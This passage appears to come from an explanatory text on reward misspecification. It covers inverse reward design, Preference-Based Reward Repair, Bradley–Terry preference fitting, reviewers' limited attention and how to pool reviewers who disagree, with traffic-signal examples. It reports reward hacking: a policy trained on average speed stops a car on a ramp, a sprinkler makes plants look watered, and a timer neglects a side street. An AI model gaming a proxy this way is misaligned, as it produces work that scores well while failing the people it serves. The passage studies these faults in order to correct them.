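Here w is a candidate for the true reward and P(w) is its prior probability. V(w) is the value, under w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the designer's test situations. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

Suppose a designer had two possible proxies, waiting time on the main road and waiting time for everyone, and chose the first. The next table uses the waiting times from the neglected side street example in the first section, with β = 1 per 1,000 seconds and both candidates equally likely at the start.

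| Designer's test traffic | Chance of writing this proxy if only the main road matters | Chance if everyone matters | Probability that only the main road matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side-street cars | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 side-street cars an hour | 73% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The first row is the case the method was built for. The tests contained no side-street cars, so they don't show whether side-street waiting matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this uncertainty cautiously by drawing several candidate rewards from the distribution and choosing the behaviour whose lowest score across them is highest.

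Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed the proxy literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious one mostly avoided it. The cautious robot did less well when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. They also note that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Caution has another drawback at a junction, where the controller can't steer around a risk because giving one group a green means giving another a red.

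The method fails in the second row because it assumes that the proxy works well in the designer's own tests. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes the same assumption. If the side street was already neglected in those tests, the method infers that the neglect is acceptable to the designer. The car that stops on the ramp is a similar case, because the fault appears in the training simulation itself.

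### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method proposed in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a proxy that already produces bad behaviour. It keeps the proxy and adds a learned correction g, a neural network that adjusts the reward at each step:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and records runs from that policy and from a trusted one. A person sees one run of each kind and chooses the better one. The method then fits g to all the choices so far and starts the next round.

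To connect choices with rewards, PBRR uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which

chance of preferring run 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. The standard approach adjusts the reward until it makes the observed choices likely. PBRR adds two penalties to keep the correction small where it isn't needed:

- If the original proxy ranked a pair correctly, the method penalises any correction to either run.
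- If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, it penalises corrections to the preferred run only, so the cheapest repair is to lower the reward of the worse run.

Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. The second penalty is based on a guess that faulty proxies usually overrate bad behaviour, as average speed does on the ramp. Without the penalties, the correction tended to raise the reward for whatever the trusted policy did, including its mistakes.

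### One round on the ramp

The twenty cars from the first section can illustrate a round of reward correction, with average speed in metres per second as the score for a run.

1. Training on average speed produces a policy that stops the car on the ramp. Its run scores 28.5.
2. The trusted policy, which imitates human drivers, merges. Its run scores 25.
3. A person watches both and prefers the run in which the car merges. Under the current reward, the chance of that choice was only 3%.
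4. The method fits the correction. The penalty keeps the merging run near 25, so the other run has to lose reward. A correction of −7 brings it down to 21.5, and the chance of the observed choice rises to 97%.
5. The method trains a new policy on the repaired reward.

The intended result is a lower reward for standing still on the ramp, but the choice in step 3 doesn't show which steps of the run should receive the −7. The blocked run also has highway traffic at 30 m/s, so the network could learn to penalise fast traffic instead. The next policy might then slow the highway down and still leave the car on the ramp, which a further comparison would reveal. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by asking people for a reason with each choice and training the reward model to predict both. In this example, the reason "the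 ramp car never merged" would resolve the ambiguity.

### How well repair worked in simulation

In the main experiments, a program, instead of people, chose between runs. It chose at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities calculated from the true reward. Three of the four tasks come from the simulators that Pan and colleagues used, and the fourth is the robot that waters tomatoes. In the insulin task, health is the true reward and cost is the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

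| Task | Fault in the proxy | Comparisons per round | PBRR against learning a reward from scratch, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp | Speed instead of commute time | 361 | About equal |
| Tomatoes | Sprinkler makes plants look watered | 361 | Better |
| Insulin | Cost instead of health | 1,521 | Better |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | 6,241 | Better |

The researchers also compared PBRR with two other ways of learning a correction. One showed people only runs from the current policy. On the tomato task, that policy kept returning to the sprinkler, so the comparisons never covered the tomatoes elsewhere. A further alternative, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues, collected no judgements and penalised the policy for deviating from the trusted one.

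Across nine training runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on each task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun. PBRR also outperformed the trusted policy on all four tasks. Using a randomly initialised network instead of a trusted policy for the comparisons worked nearly as well. On the ramp, repairing the reward solves the problem, but there is no clear evidence that it needs fewer comparisons than starting again.

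Long training can still expose a fault in a repaired reward. The repaired insulin reward led to worse results when training continued well beyond the length used during repair, but the traffic reward did not.

Simulated judges are also more convenient than real ones. At a minute per comparison, a human reviewer would need six hours for one round on the ramp and 104 hours for one round on the epidemic. But the 361 ramp comparisons involve only 38 runs, so the reviewer could rank those runs once instead.

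Real judges may not follow the assumed formula either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used comparisons by real people in a small grid world. Fitting a model based on summed rewards to these comparisons often failed to recover a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), human labellers disagree in about 25% of cases, and earlier studies found that having 10% of labels wrong can do significant damage. The PBRR experiments included extra noise only on the tomato task. Doubling the noise, so that a pair judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time, made the results worse.

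### What the guarantees cover

The main theorem concerns *regret*, the true reward lost over all rounds by not using the best policy. For a version of PBRR, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds cuts the average loss per round by about half. The proof assumes that the true reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights and features have known limits, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires the method to compare other pairs of policies when those would be much more informative. The main experiments left that step out, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

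A second theorem doesn't need the extra step. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the trusted policy. This requires error-free judgements of every possible pair of runs, and a repaired reward that agrees with all of those judgements. The simulated judges made errors, so the experiments don't meet these conditions either.

The paper also gives a small example in which the repaired policy beats the trusted one, every new comparison agrees with the reward, and learning stops before reaching the best option. Similarly, if the old timer already neglected the side street, reviewers could prefer a slightly better policy each time, and nothing would prompt a further correction to the reward.

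### Long waits that reviewers don't see

Comparisons work well for the ramp exploit because training makes it common, but they can miss a policy's neglect of a quiet road, as random test traffic can. If 2% of runs contain a side-street arrival, there is a 68% chance that none of the 19 runs recorded from a policy in a round will show the neglect.

Short clips also hide long waits because twenty seconds of a six-minute wait look like any other red light. PBRR avoids this by comparing whole runs, except in the insulin task, where it compares thirds of a run. But in a whole run, reviewers may watch the busy road and overlook the single car waiting on the other.

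Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models limited attention by multiplying the true difference between two options by the reviewer's attention. An even split of votes can then mean either that the options are equally good or that an important difference was hard to see, and the votes alone can't show which. The number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/(attention² × difference²), so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

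More human votes don't always help correct the reward. In a traffic version of an example from Xing, A is the best of three signal timings and C is the worst. All comparisons involving A use dim night footage, while those between B and C use clear daytime footage.

| Timing | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.20 |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 1.28 |
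| C | 40% | 12% | – | 0.52 |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward ranks B above A. If reviewers see each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by the sums in the last column. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that this is the same ranking a Borda count gives, a voting method that adds up each option's wins over the others.

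Xing's data do not involve traffic. In one experiment, 25 people judged the angles of bars on a screen, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. They also answered faster when the difference was larger, so Xing recommends recording response times. Response times may not reveal that a reviewer missed a side street, since someone who never notices the waiting car could also answer quickly. It seems safer to show the longest wait on each approach beside the video and, as when testing a policy, to select the runs with the longest waits.

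### Reviewers who disagree

Even reviewers who see everything may disagree about whose wait matters. Suppose the 1,020 drivers from the first section's example vote on the change that cuts main-road waits from 21 seconds to 20 and raises side-street waits from 40 to 400. If they all vote for their own road, 98% support the change, although total waiting rises from 21,800 to 28,000 seconds an hour. Pooling votes can therefore give a small group's losses even less weight than averaging does, because a vote doesn't measure how much someone gains or loses.

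Research on language models has found related problems. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with controlled preference data, fitting one reward to everyone's preferences systematically served minority groups worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to answer bluntly because 60% of reviewers prefer it, leaving the other 40% poorly served. It proposes a separate model for each user, which can't work at a junction because everyone shares the same lights.

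*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that treats the choice of how to combine judgements as another value judgement. The designers of a traffic signal could make that choice openly by fitting a separate reward to each group's judgements, then combining the rewards with the rank weights or limits from the previous section. The reviewers would need to include enough side-street residents to fit a separate reward to their judgements.
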